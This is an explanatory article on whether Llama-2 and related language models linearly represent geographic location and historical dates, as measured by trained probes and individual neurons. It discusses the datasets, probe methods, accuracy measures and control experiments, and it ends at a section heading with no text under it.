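# Space and time in Llama-2 and related language models: evidence from trained probes and from single neurons

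## What is claimed, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Llama-2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023. A large language model computes how probable each word or piece of a word is to come next in a text, and it writes by picking from those probabilities one piece at a time. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented plain versions and versions tuned for conversation. The models have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

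Three months later, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that these models represent the approximate locations of places and the approximate dates of people, works and events. They passed newspaper headlines and the names of places, historical figures, songs, books and films through the plain models, and saved the vector (the list of numbers) that the model computed for each. Multiplying each number in a place's vector by a fixed weight and adding the results gives the place's approximate latitude. A different set of weights gives the longitude, and another gives the year in which a person died. For places around the world, the method explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates in the largest model, when tested on names not used to choose the weights. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single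 units inside the models, "space neurons" and "time neurons", that track the same quantities.

Llama-2 was trained to predict the next piece of text, across about 2 trillion pieces, not to predict coordinates. Some of that text states where places are, and far more of it mentions related places together, such as Dallas and Texas.

### From a name to a vector

Llama-2 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, represents each token of the text as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and processes those vectors through 32 successive layers.

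A token's vector starts out as an entry in a lookup table, so at this point it is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adds to it twice. If h is the vector on entering a layer, the two steps are

h′ = h + Attention(N(h))

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(N(h′))

where N rescales the vector to a standard size. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Llama-2's predecessor, motivates this rescaling of inputs by the stability of training. Attention is the step that carries information between tokens: it adds to one token's vector a mixture computed from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens.

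The residual stream is the vector that persists through the layers. Each layer only adds to it, so its value after layer 20 is the starting vector plus forty contributions, two from each layer. Taking a weighted sum of the whole vector's entries gives the same result as taking that weighted sum for each part and adding the results. Attention in Llama-2 uses only the current token and earlier ones, so in "Los Angeles" only the last token's vector can depend on the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, once for every layer. An "activation" is any such internal value for a particular input, whether a whole vector or the output of a single unit.

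### Neurons

The feed-forward step consists of many small units, the neurons, which all carry out the same calculation with different weights. *LLaMA* sets their number at two-thirds of four times the vector's length, which for Llama-2-7B comes to about 11,000 per layer and some 350,000 in the whole model. Write x for the rescaled residual stream at one token. A neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), with SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

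and the layer adds a × w_down to the residual stream. Each of w_gate, w_up and w_down is a list of 4,096 weights belonging to that neuron. The dot stands for a weighted sum: multiply matching entries and add. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU leaves a large positive number almost as it was and turns a large negative one into nearly zero.

Suppose w_gate · x is 3 and w_up · x is −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts about 5.7 times w_down from the residual stream. If w_gate · x were −5 instead, SiLU would give about −0.03 and the neuron would contribute almost nothing. The gate therefore controls how much of the signed value w_up · x gets through. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) writes the same calculation for a whole layer as W_down·(SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x)), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and each neuron has one row of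 W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down. *Prox* (2026) describes this design as the most widely adopted gated variant in modern models, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples.

Neurons in older networks had a single list of input weights, which made it fairly clear what each neuron responds to, but a gated neuron has two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the weights of 12 models, including Llama-2-7B, and found many neurons whose two input lists point in nearly unrelated directions but still seem to concern the same concept. They also note that reversing the signs of w_up and w_down together does not change the neuron's effect on the residual stream. Whether the activation of a neuron that tracks latitude rises or falls towards the north is therefore an accident of training.

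### Directions, probes and superposition

Any list of 4,096 weights that are not all zero defines a direction in the residual stream. There are infinitely many directions, and a given direction need not correspond to any component of the model. A neuron, by contrast, is a component with three such lists of weights, set by training, and one output number, a, per token. The residual stream does not hold this number as a separate entry. The layer adds a × w_down to the stream, and later layers receive only the sum, which includes the contributions of thousands of other neurons.

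We can compare a direction with a neuron by taking the cosine between the direction and one of the neuron's weight lists. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is typically around 1/64 in size, so even a moderate value is unlikely to be chance. Gurnee and Tegmark used this kind of comparison to find their space and time neurons.

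The direction they compared the neurons with came from a linear probe. A linear probe is a formula of the form

latitude ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

in which x₁, x₂ and so on are the entries of an activation vector. The researcher fits the weights on places whose latitude is known and leaves the model itself alone. The list of weights, seen as a direction, is the probe direction. The arithmetic is the same as in a neuron's w_up · x. But the probe's weights come from a researcher with an atlas, and the neuron's from next-token prediction alone.

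One reason to prefer directions to neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. This is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for far more than 4,096 directions that are nearly at right angles and so barely interfere with one another. If Llama-2 stores latitude this way, each neuron will track it poorly, but a direction may track it well. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this, and they treat a probe's score as an approximate upper bound on how far the model represents a quantity, and the best single neuron's score as a lower bound.

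The broader idea behind linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known wording, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, all but 16 of them from the last two years of the count. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as one the hypothesis never covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a feature is represented linearly to be tied to a single model, layer,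 feature and dataset.

Their demand matters, as work on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello shows. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones in its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. The board was therefore linearly decodable, but not in the terms people had first thought of. Lee and colleagues list Gurnee and Tegmark's result among the supporting examples for the hypothesis. The result was unusual when it appeared, because earlier evidence had come almost entirely from features that are either present or absent, whereas latitude varies continuously.

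### Three claims

The claim "Llama-2 has a linear representation of latitude" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over the result comes from people switching between these meanings.

1. Latitude is linearly decodable. A probe fitted on some places predicts the latitude of other places from their activations.
2. The model itself represents latitude along a direction. Training produced a direction that stands for latitude, and the probe found it rather than putting it together from other information.
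3. The model uses that direction. Later calculations depend on it, so that moving an activation along it changes the output in the way a change of latitude should.

By itself, a good probe score on new examples shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. The model may still have no latitude direction of its own. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could use each country's average latitude as a weight and predict roughly the right latitude for most places, but the geographic information would then be in the probe's weights.

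A more general worry is that a linear probe can decode a variable even from a network that was never trained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, took points on a square, scrambled their two coordinates through a fixed set of random waves and fed the result to a small untrained network with random weights. When the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. They then reversed the prediction, using the coordinates to predict the network's activations. In a wide untrained network, the coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in activations, against 99% in a network of the same width trained to recover the coordinates under a penalty on large weights. Much of the variation in the untrained network therefore came from nonlinear functions of the coordinates, which the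 probe ignored.

This was a simulation, and the rest of the study concerns vision models, so it does not show that Llama-2's map is an artefact. The study's standard is also stricter than claim 2, because it requires the probed quantity to dominate the activations. A language model's residual stream carries grammar, topic and much else besides location, so latitude could have its own direction there and still fail the backward test. But the simulation does show that finding a quantity with a probe is not enough to conclude that the model has learned it.

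Lee and colleagues instead distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Their definition of formation requires only that some linear formula predict the feature within a set tolerance, so it covers claim 1 and leaves claim 2 open. They are firm that probing cannot settle whether a model uses a representation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point and describes a remedy from Elazar and colleagues, which is to remove the decodable direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. Researchers went further with the Othello network and obtained about the most direct evidence of use possible. *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, a post on that work, reports that they changed the activations along the probe's directions to encode a different board, and the network then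 made moves that were legal on the new board.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may not use a feature just because a probe can decode it. They still call the space and time neurons very strong evidence that the model "makes use of" spatial and temporal features. The neurons give this claim some support, since a neuron aligned with a probe's latitude direction is a part of the model itself that responds to latitude. An intervention is needed to find out whether the neuron's output affects the next token.

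### Surface statistics or a world model

The result drew attention well beyond specialists because it bore on an older debate. One side holds that language models learn an enormous number of correlations between words but nothing that amounts to understanding. The other holds that predicting text well enough forces a network to build a world model, a compact internal model of whatever process produced the text. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay on the original Othello experiments, framed the debate in these terms and argued that it matters in practice because a system that relies on spurious correlations may fail on unfamiliar data and is harder to align with human values. Gurnee and Tegmark extended the question from Othello, a closed toy world of 64 squares, to a full-sized language model and the actual Earth.

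The paper's conclusion became more cautious from one version to the next. The first preprint, of October 2023, concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". A revised version referred to "preliminary evidence" and the "basic ingredients of a world model". The version for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, also changed the opening contrast, so that the alternative to superficial statistics became "more coherent and grounded representations". This is much easier to defend, because claims 1 and 2 would be enough to support it, whereas a world model in any ordinary sense must also be something the system uses.

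The main published objection came from Gary Marcus, within days of the first version. In *muddles about models*, he accepted the data but argued that a correlation between activations and locations is not a causal, semantic model of the world. He pointed to the North American cities that the probe had placed in the Atlantic. He also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that the model would use those positions if asked for the distance between two cities.

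Davis's doubt is the stronger part of this criticism because it directly addresses claim 3 and proposes a test. The probe places some cities in the Atlantic, but this does not by itself show that the model's information is poor, because badly fitted probe weights can cause the same error. Davis also complained that the supposed model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for the probe's target, so it does not show how Llama-2 arranges longitude.

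The language researcher Sebastian Ruder made a milder criticism in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* He liked the finding but thought it unsurprising, since much older and simpler word vectors already capture some geography, and he asked for comparisons with them.

The dispute was still open in 2025, when Mitchell, in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, judged that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was missing and that nobody had defined the term rigorously. She suggested asking which questions a system with a given world model should be able to answer. Davis's question about distances is one example, but it is hard to put to Llama-2. In preliminary experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark found that the models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps, so there was no simple behaviour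 for testing whether the map matters.

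## How a trained probe reads coordinates and dates from the residual stream

There is no simple way to test for a map inside Llama-2 from its answers, so the case for one has to start from its activations. The meaning of the probes' scores depends on which names Gurnee and Tegmark chose, how they fitted the probes' weights and how they measured the errors.

### Six lists of names

Three of the datasets contain places, and three contain people, works or events.

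| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Dante Alighieri |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
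| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | (New York Times headlines) |

The world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and includes towns, natural features and structures such as buildings. A model cannot locate a village that was missing from its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark dropped every place whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. They filtered the songs, films and books in the same way. They added colleges, counties, cities and postcodes to the US list, and left out cities of fewer than 500 people and everything outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. The New York list is the city government's register of places such as schools, churches, bridges and housing projects, with a large number of buoys removed.

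Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous historical figures who died in each decade, using each person's Wikidata ID number as an imperfect measure of fame. Three hundred full decades would give 105,000 names, more than the dataset contains, so many early decades must have far fewer than 350. The headlines come from the first ten pages of the printed New York Times and from five desks that cover current events. They removed headlines with a question mark because they wanted headlines about events that a reader could date.

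About a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe on the last token would have read the word "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reordered these names, for example to "Iowa's Dallas County". Information about the state still reaches the last token through attention, but the probe no longer reads the state's own token. Other geographic biases remain in the data. English Wikipedia covers the English-speaking world more heavily, and the dataset has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so the word "station" is a hint about location.

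### Fitting the weights

Each name goes through the model by itself, after the beginning-of-sequence token. At each layer of the 7B model, the activations for the world dataset form a table with 39,585 rows, one per place, and 4,096 columns. For the 70B model, the table has 8,192 columns. Each layer has its own probe.

Before fitting, the researchers set aside some of the names as a test set. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with the original split, and judging by the number of names scored, the test set holds about a fifth of each list. A purely random split would leak information in two of the datasets. If one building of New York University were in the training set and another in the test set, the probe could score well on the second because it had learned the location of the first. The researchers therefore kept all locations in one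 complex on the same side of the split, and did the same with all works by one artist or author.

The fitting method is ridge regression. Write A for the table of training activations and Y for the matching table of true values, with one column for latitude and one for longitude. Ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second adds up the squared weights, and the number λ sets how much large weights cost. A formula gives the best weights directly, with no gradual training:

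W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. (If the averages of the activations and targets are not zero, the researcher subtracts them first, which does the work of the constant b in the probe formula given earlier.)

The penalty matters because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Without it, the fit can put a very large weight on a direction with almost no variation and use tiny accidental differences between training names to correct its last errors, which makes its predictions worse for new names. Ridge regression shrinks the weights most along these low-variation directions. It multiplies the weight that a fit without a penalty would give each principal direction of the data by d/(d + λ), where d is the sum of the squared training activations along that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with d = 1,000 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with d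 = 1 keeps 9%.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, using only the training names. In principle, this means leaving out one name, fitting the probe on the others, predicting the missing name's coordinates or date, and repeating this for every name and every candidate λ. For ridge regression, all these errors can be calculated from a single fit per λ, so the search takes little compute.

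### Three measures of accuracy

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always answers with the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

An R² of 0.91 leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is still about 30% of the coordinate's standard deviation (the square root of 0.09 is 0.3). Barenholtz reports the errors of the repeated 7B probe in kilometres and years. Among some 6,000 test places, half the predictions fell within about 760 km of the true position. For historical figures, the median error was 95 years over a range of nearly 2,800 years. A probe this accurate can usually distinguish Spain from Sweden, but it can't reliably locate a particular city.

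R² measures error relative to the spread of the data, so scores on different datasets are not directly comparable. Errors of a few kilometres can give a modest score within New York City but would give a very high score on the world map.

The Spearman correlation depends only on order. It is 1 if the probe ranks every place correctly from south to north, even if the predicted latitudes are far off. If each prediction lies halfway between the true latitude and the average, the Spearman correlation is still 1. But each error is half the true latitude's deviation from the average, so its square is a quarter of the squared deviation, and R² is 0.75.

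Gurnee and Tegmark also report the proximity error because, as they point out, missing a city on the US East Coast by 500 km is much worse than missing one in Siberia by the same distance. The proximity error of a place is the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Suppose a test set contains Philadelphia and ten other places, and the probe puts Philadelphia 500 km from its true position. It puts Baltimore, New York, Boston and Pittsburgh 150, 200, 400 and 450 km from that position, and the other six places more than 500 km from it. Four of the ten predictions are closer than Philadelphia's own, so its proximity error is 0.4. If the probe also misses the Siberian city of Yakutsk by 500 km but puts no other place within that distance of the city's true position, the error for Yakutsk is 0. Random guessing averages 0.5,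 because a prediction unrelated to the place is equally likely to fall anywhere when the predictions are ranked by distance.

### Scores by dataset, model and layer

The table gives R² on the test names at 60% of the model's depth, which for the 7B model is about layer 19 of 32. Each cell lists the ridge probe's score first, then a nonlinear probe's.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
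|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

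The ridge scores rise with model size in every row. The gain on world places is small, and the proximity error there, averaged over countries, was 0.071 for both the smallest and the largest model. Headlines gain the most in R², from 0.564 to 0.746. If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would correspond to a typical error of about a year and a half, even though headlines usually contain no date.

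The probe is least accurate on New York City. Even with an R² of 0.359, the typical error is 80% of the standard deviation, and the proximity error, averaged over boroughs, is 0.262. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score, since few of the city's schools and housing projects appear often in text. They took the rise from 0.219 to 0.359 as a sign that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

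Accuracy also depends on the layer. In all six datasets, it rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves begin after the first layer, so they don't show how much a probe could read before any processing. Barenholtz tested this with a probe on the 7B model's layer 0, where the vector is still the lookup-table entry for the name's last token. The probe scored 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death. The same method scored 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 later in the model. Even the last token of a name carries some information about the name's language, and so about the place. Averaging the lookup-table entries of all the tokens in a name raised the score for year of death to 0.52 but hardly changed the scores for places. Some of the information is therefore readable before any processing, but most of the rise across the layers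 comes from the model's processing.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same test on six models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and these did markedly worse than Llama-2. The six ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Barenholtz got 0.74 on coordinates and 0.70 on year of death from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, against 0.87 and 0.78 from Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2-7B scores closely match the published ones. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. This is plausible, but the two families also differ in other ways, and nobody varied the amount of text by itself.

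### Changing the words around the name

In Llama-2 70B, a prompt asking for a place's latitude and longitude before its name made little or no difference to the probe's accuracy. If the model recalled locations only on request, the prompt should have helped, because attention lets an earlier question affect what the model computes at the name's last token. Hints that a place is in the United States or in New York City did not help much either, even though they could distinguish places that share a name, such as "City Hall".

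Gurnee and Tegmark had reason to expect this result, because a language model processing "Fenway Park" cannot determine whether the next sentence will be about baseball, Boston or parking. Training therefore encourages the model to prepare information that would suit any continuation. The result is consistent with that explanation, but it would also be consistent with a model that computes locations for every name and rarely uses them.

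Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, but less, probably because capitals break the name into unfamiliar fragments that the model has trouble putting back together. The representation is therefore robust to sensible changes of context, but random text before the name makes information about the place harder to recover from the activation.

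For headlines, the probe did noticeably better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word. The last word may be as uninformative as "Hajj" or "talks", whereas the full stop has no content of its own to represent, and the model seems to store a summary of the sentence there. A low score at one token therefore does not mean that the model lacks the information, which may be stored at the next token.

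### What the comparison with a nonlinear probe supports

The claim that the representation is linear rests mainly on the second number in each cell of the table. It comes from a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the 7B model this network has over a million weights, compared with 8,192 for the two coordinates of the ridge probe. It can bend, combine and threshold the activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. If latitude were stored in some tangled form that only a nonlinear formula could undo, the network should win clearly.

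A nonlinear probe scores higher than the linear ridge probe in nine of the eighteen comparisons, and its largest gain in R² is 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

The comparison supports the second, weaker reading, that a weighted sum extracts nearly everything this particular network can extract. In several cases the network scores lower than the weighted sum, for example 0.467 against 0.564 on headlines in the 7B model. A network of this kind can imitate a weighted sum almost perfectly, so its lower score reflects the difficulty of fitting a million weights to some 23,000 headlines. The score is not evidence against nonlinear structure in the activations, and a better-tuned nonlinear probe might find more.

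A linear probe can predict latitude well even if the model represents it along a curve rather than a straight line. A vector with thousands of entries usually contains many different functions of the same quantity, and a weighted sum of those functions can approximate latitude.

### Probes with fewer weights

A probe's score on the names it was trained on would be almost useless, because a probe with 4,096 or 8,192 weights per coordinate can partly fit even random data. About 31,700 world places are available for fitting. If their latitudes were shuffled at random, an unpenalised linear fit with 4,096 weights would still explain about 13% of the variance in the training set, because it has roughly one weight for every eight places. With the 8,192 weights of the 70B model, the figure would be 26% for the world places and 52% for the smaller New York list.

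A probe that had only memorised individual names would score poorly on unseen ones. If it were fitted to shuffled latitudes, for example, it would predict new places no better than the average latitude does. An R² of 0.9 on unseen names therefore cannot come from memorisation, but the probe could still have learned general rules that have little to do with a map in the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark directly reduced the number of weights a probe could fit by training it on principal components. These are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, ranked by how much they vary and computed without using coordinates or dates. A probe on the first k components has only k weights to fit per target. As k increased, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R², so with few components the probe could already put names in roughly the right order but not at the right values. They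 conclude that space and time account for enough of the variation to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its additional weights mainly to convert the model's own scale into degrees and years. The first components separated types of entity, such as cities from natural features, so a handful was not enough.

Barenholtz found that a probe using only 300 components scores nearly as well as one using every dimension. For Llama-2-7B, the 300-component probe scored 0.86 for latitude, 0.87 for longitude and 0.76 for year of death, compared with 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78 using all 4,096 dimensions.

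This makes it hard to attribute the high scores to the probe having too many weights. It is weaker evidence that the model "explicitly represents" space, as Gurnee and Tegmark put it. In a list of places from around the world, the largest differences between names probably include language, country and region, which all correlate with latitude. A component that separates European from African places would order them fairly well from north to south without being a latitude axis. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries and centuries out of the probe's training data.

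### What the spelling of a name reveals

Information in the activations comes from either the input or the model's weights. If the input alone predicts latitude well, a high probe score is weaker evidence about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places by training several standard predictors on the names alone, without a language model. The predictors used only counts of each two- to four-character sequence in a name, and reached an R² of 0.61 on world places, 0.46 on US places and 0.33 on New York City places.

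Garg treats such a score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

(R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

For world places in the 70B model, this is (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39, or 77%. The lowest value across the world and US datasets is 63%, for US places in the 7B model. By these measures, Llama-2's activations clearly contain geographic information that the spelling of the names does not.

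The result for New York City is the opposite. The 7B model's score of 0.22 is below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.36 is slightly above it but within the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37). Many names on the New York list contain a borough or a number that reveals the location. The score is therefore not evidence of a map of the city, and Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion about maps of single cities loses most of its support. One could object that the comparison is not quite even, because some of Garg's predictors are nonlinear while the published probes are linear. The improvement with model size on identical names also needs some explanation, but a larger model may simply keep more detail about the spelling in a form that a linear probe can use.

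### The untrained network as a control

In another control, the researcher keeps the network's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones, then feeds it the same inputs and fits the same kind of probe. Whatever this probe achieves comes from the inputs and the architecture, not from the network's training. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues showed that such a probe can achieve a great deal.

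Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied this control to a transformer that other researchers had trained on random routes through Manhattan. The model takes a starting intersection, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and predicts the next turn. It never receives a latitude or longitude. For each of about 4,500 intersections, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the moments when the simulated taxi was there, and subtracted the overall average. They fitted ridge regression on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the other 20%.

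At layer 6, the probe reached an R² of 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. On a randomly initialised network of the same design, it reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so it explained about half the variance without any training of the network. This is probably because neighbouring intersections appear in rides with similar starting points and destinations. Even an untrained network gives each starting-point and destination token its own vector and passes part of it on, so the averages for neighbouring intersections are similar.

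Unexplained variance fell from about half in the control to just over 1% in the trained network, which is strong evidence that training organised the information. Without the control, an R² of 0.5 on the same task might have looked respectable, but it would have been no evidence of learning.

The Manhattan model also shows that a probe can score almost perfectly while information other than location shapes the activations. When Beckmann and colleagues clustered its intersections by similarity at layer 18, the clusters matched the sets of legal turns much better than geography (0.57 versus 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also state that they did not show that the model uses the decoded coordinates. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from a separate direction-finding mechanism, which they tested by intervention.

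Gurnee and Tegmark's paper does not compare Llama-2 with an untrained version. The scores from layer 0 and from the spelling of names suggest that a probe on an untrained version would score far above zero on world places, but well below 0.88. It would score above zero because the activations would still carry information about which tokens a name contains.

### Probes on newer models

Later studies have probed newer models for time and place, but their scores are not directly comparable with those for Llama-2 because they used different inputs and targets. In the most extensive study of time, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Bhatia, Isa and colleagues wrote dates from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, using three formats, including 2023-07-03 and "03 July 2023". For each language and layer, they averaged the activations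 for each year over several inputs and measured how well a linear probe recovers the year. They call the resulting R² "temporal linearity".

The models then answered 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Models with higher temporal linearity tended to answer more accurately in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and nearly absent in Hausa (0.10).

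In Arabic and Hausa, how the tokenizer splits dates predicted accuracy better. Google's Gemma 3, for example, receives the Hausa month name "Oktoba" in three pieces and the year 2034 as four separate digits. On date arithmetic, heavier splitting had a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy in Hausa, compared with −0.17 in English. A regression over 285,000 answers from 19 models found the same difference between the three languages with plentiful training text and the two with less.

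Plots of the leading principal components in Alibaba's Qwen 3 show a pattern similar to the layer curves of Llama-2. At the input, the path from 1990 to 2024 is jumbled. By layer 21, the years form nearly straight lines in English, German and Chinese, but the Hausa years remain clumped together.

This is one of the few attempts to connect a probe's score with what models can do, but it shows only a correlation. A model with better training in a language may both represent years in a more orderly way and give better answers, without one causing the other, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes. The probe also has thousands of weights fitted to only 35 years, so its score depends heavily on the penalty and on which years the researcher holds out.

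The task also differs because the year is already in the text. Recovering Dante's year of death from the name "Dante Alighieri" depends on something the model learned, whereas a probe that recovers 2023 from "2023-07-03" may be finding a representation of numbers in general. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. It identified a small set of directions for the year by swapping activations between prompts and checking the tense of the verb that followed. In the early layers, swapping in four-digit numbers not used as dates worked more than 90% of the time.

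In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered texts by date without fitting thousands of weights. They used embeddings, the vectors that companies such as OpenAI and Google return for a whole text, so they needed no access to a model's layers. They took a few texts from the beginning of a period and a few from the end, and used the difference between the two groups' vectors as a time axis. They then scored each remaining text by the cosine between its vector and that axis. The scores put US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order.

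Building a direction from a few examples leaves little room for memorisation, so the result supports the view that the information is easy to extract. However, the direction gives only an order, not dates, and a long speech contains many names and issues specific to its time. For daily news, the researchers therefore added a control that used example texts picked at random, regardless of date. If the original direction reflects time, the control should produce no chronological ordering.

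Newer models do not obviously improve on Llama-2's weak result at the scale of a single city. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B for positions within Los Angeles, before and after additional training on descriptions of local Airbnb listings. The untuned models gave larger probing errors than every tuned version. When the researchers grouped locations by the similarity of their activations in the untuned models, the groups were scattered over the city almost at random. They used a nonlinear network as the probe and reported errors instead of R², so their results cannot be compared with Llama-2's R² of 0.359 for New York and do not show whether the representation is linear.

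## Whether the probe recovers a map or only countries and centuries

The probe could also score highly on unseen places if Llama-2's activations recorded only each place's country and the probe's weights supplied the latitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves, because they expect the model to have a nearly binary feature for each country, active when a place is in that country.

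### A map built from country labels

Take six cities in three countries, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees and negative numbers for the south.

| Country | Cities | Average latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Mombasa −4, Marsabit 2 | −1 |
| Italy | Palermo 38, Trieste 46 | 42 |
| Norway | Oslo 60, Narvik 68 | 64 |

Suppose the activations contain only three numbers, k, i and n. The first is 1 for a Kenyan city and 0 otherwise, and the other two do the same for Italy and Norway. The best linear probe is

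latitude ≈ −1·k + 42·i + 64·n

It puts Palermo at the same latitude as Trieste, and Oslo at the same latitude as Narvik. Its errors are 3° for the Kenyan cities and 4° for the rest, so the squared errors add up to 82. The squared distances of the six latitudes from their overall average of 35° add up to 4,454. R² is therefore 1 − 82/4,454, or 0.98.

The total variance is the sum of the variance between country averages and the variance within countries. This probe explains all of the first and none of the second, so its R² is the first divided by the total, 4,372/4,454, which is again 0.98. The score is nearly perfect even though the activations don't encode whether a place is in the north or south of its country, or where Norway lies relative to Kenya.

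A probe with weights of 254, 39 and 47 on the same three features would predict the countries' international dialling codes with an R² of 1. This would not show that the model had arranged the world by dialling code, because a probe on country features can fit any quantity that is roughly constant within countries.

A probe can also fit maps of different shapes. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a blog post, used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict three coordinates per place, so that the predictions form a globe. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles. Country features could produce a globe as easily as a flat map, with three weights per country instead of two, so this result is not necessarily evidence of richer geographic knowledge. The post also excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could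 not correctly name their country. The model could therefore name the country of every remaining place, which is all that a probe relying on country features needs.

### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

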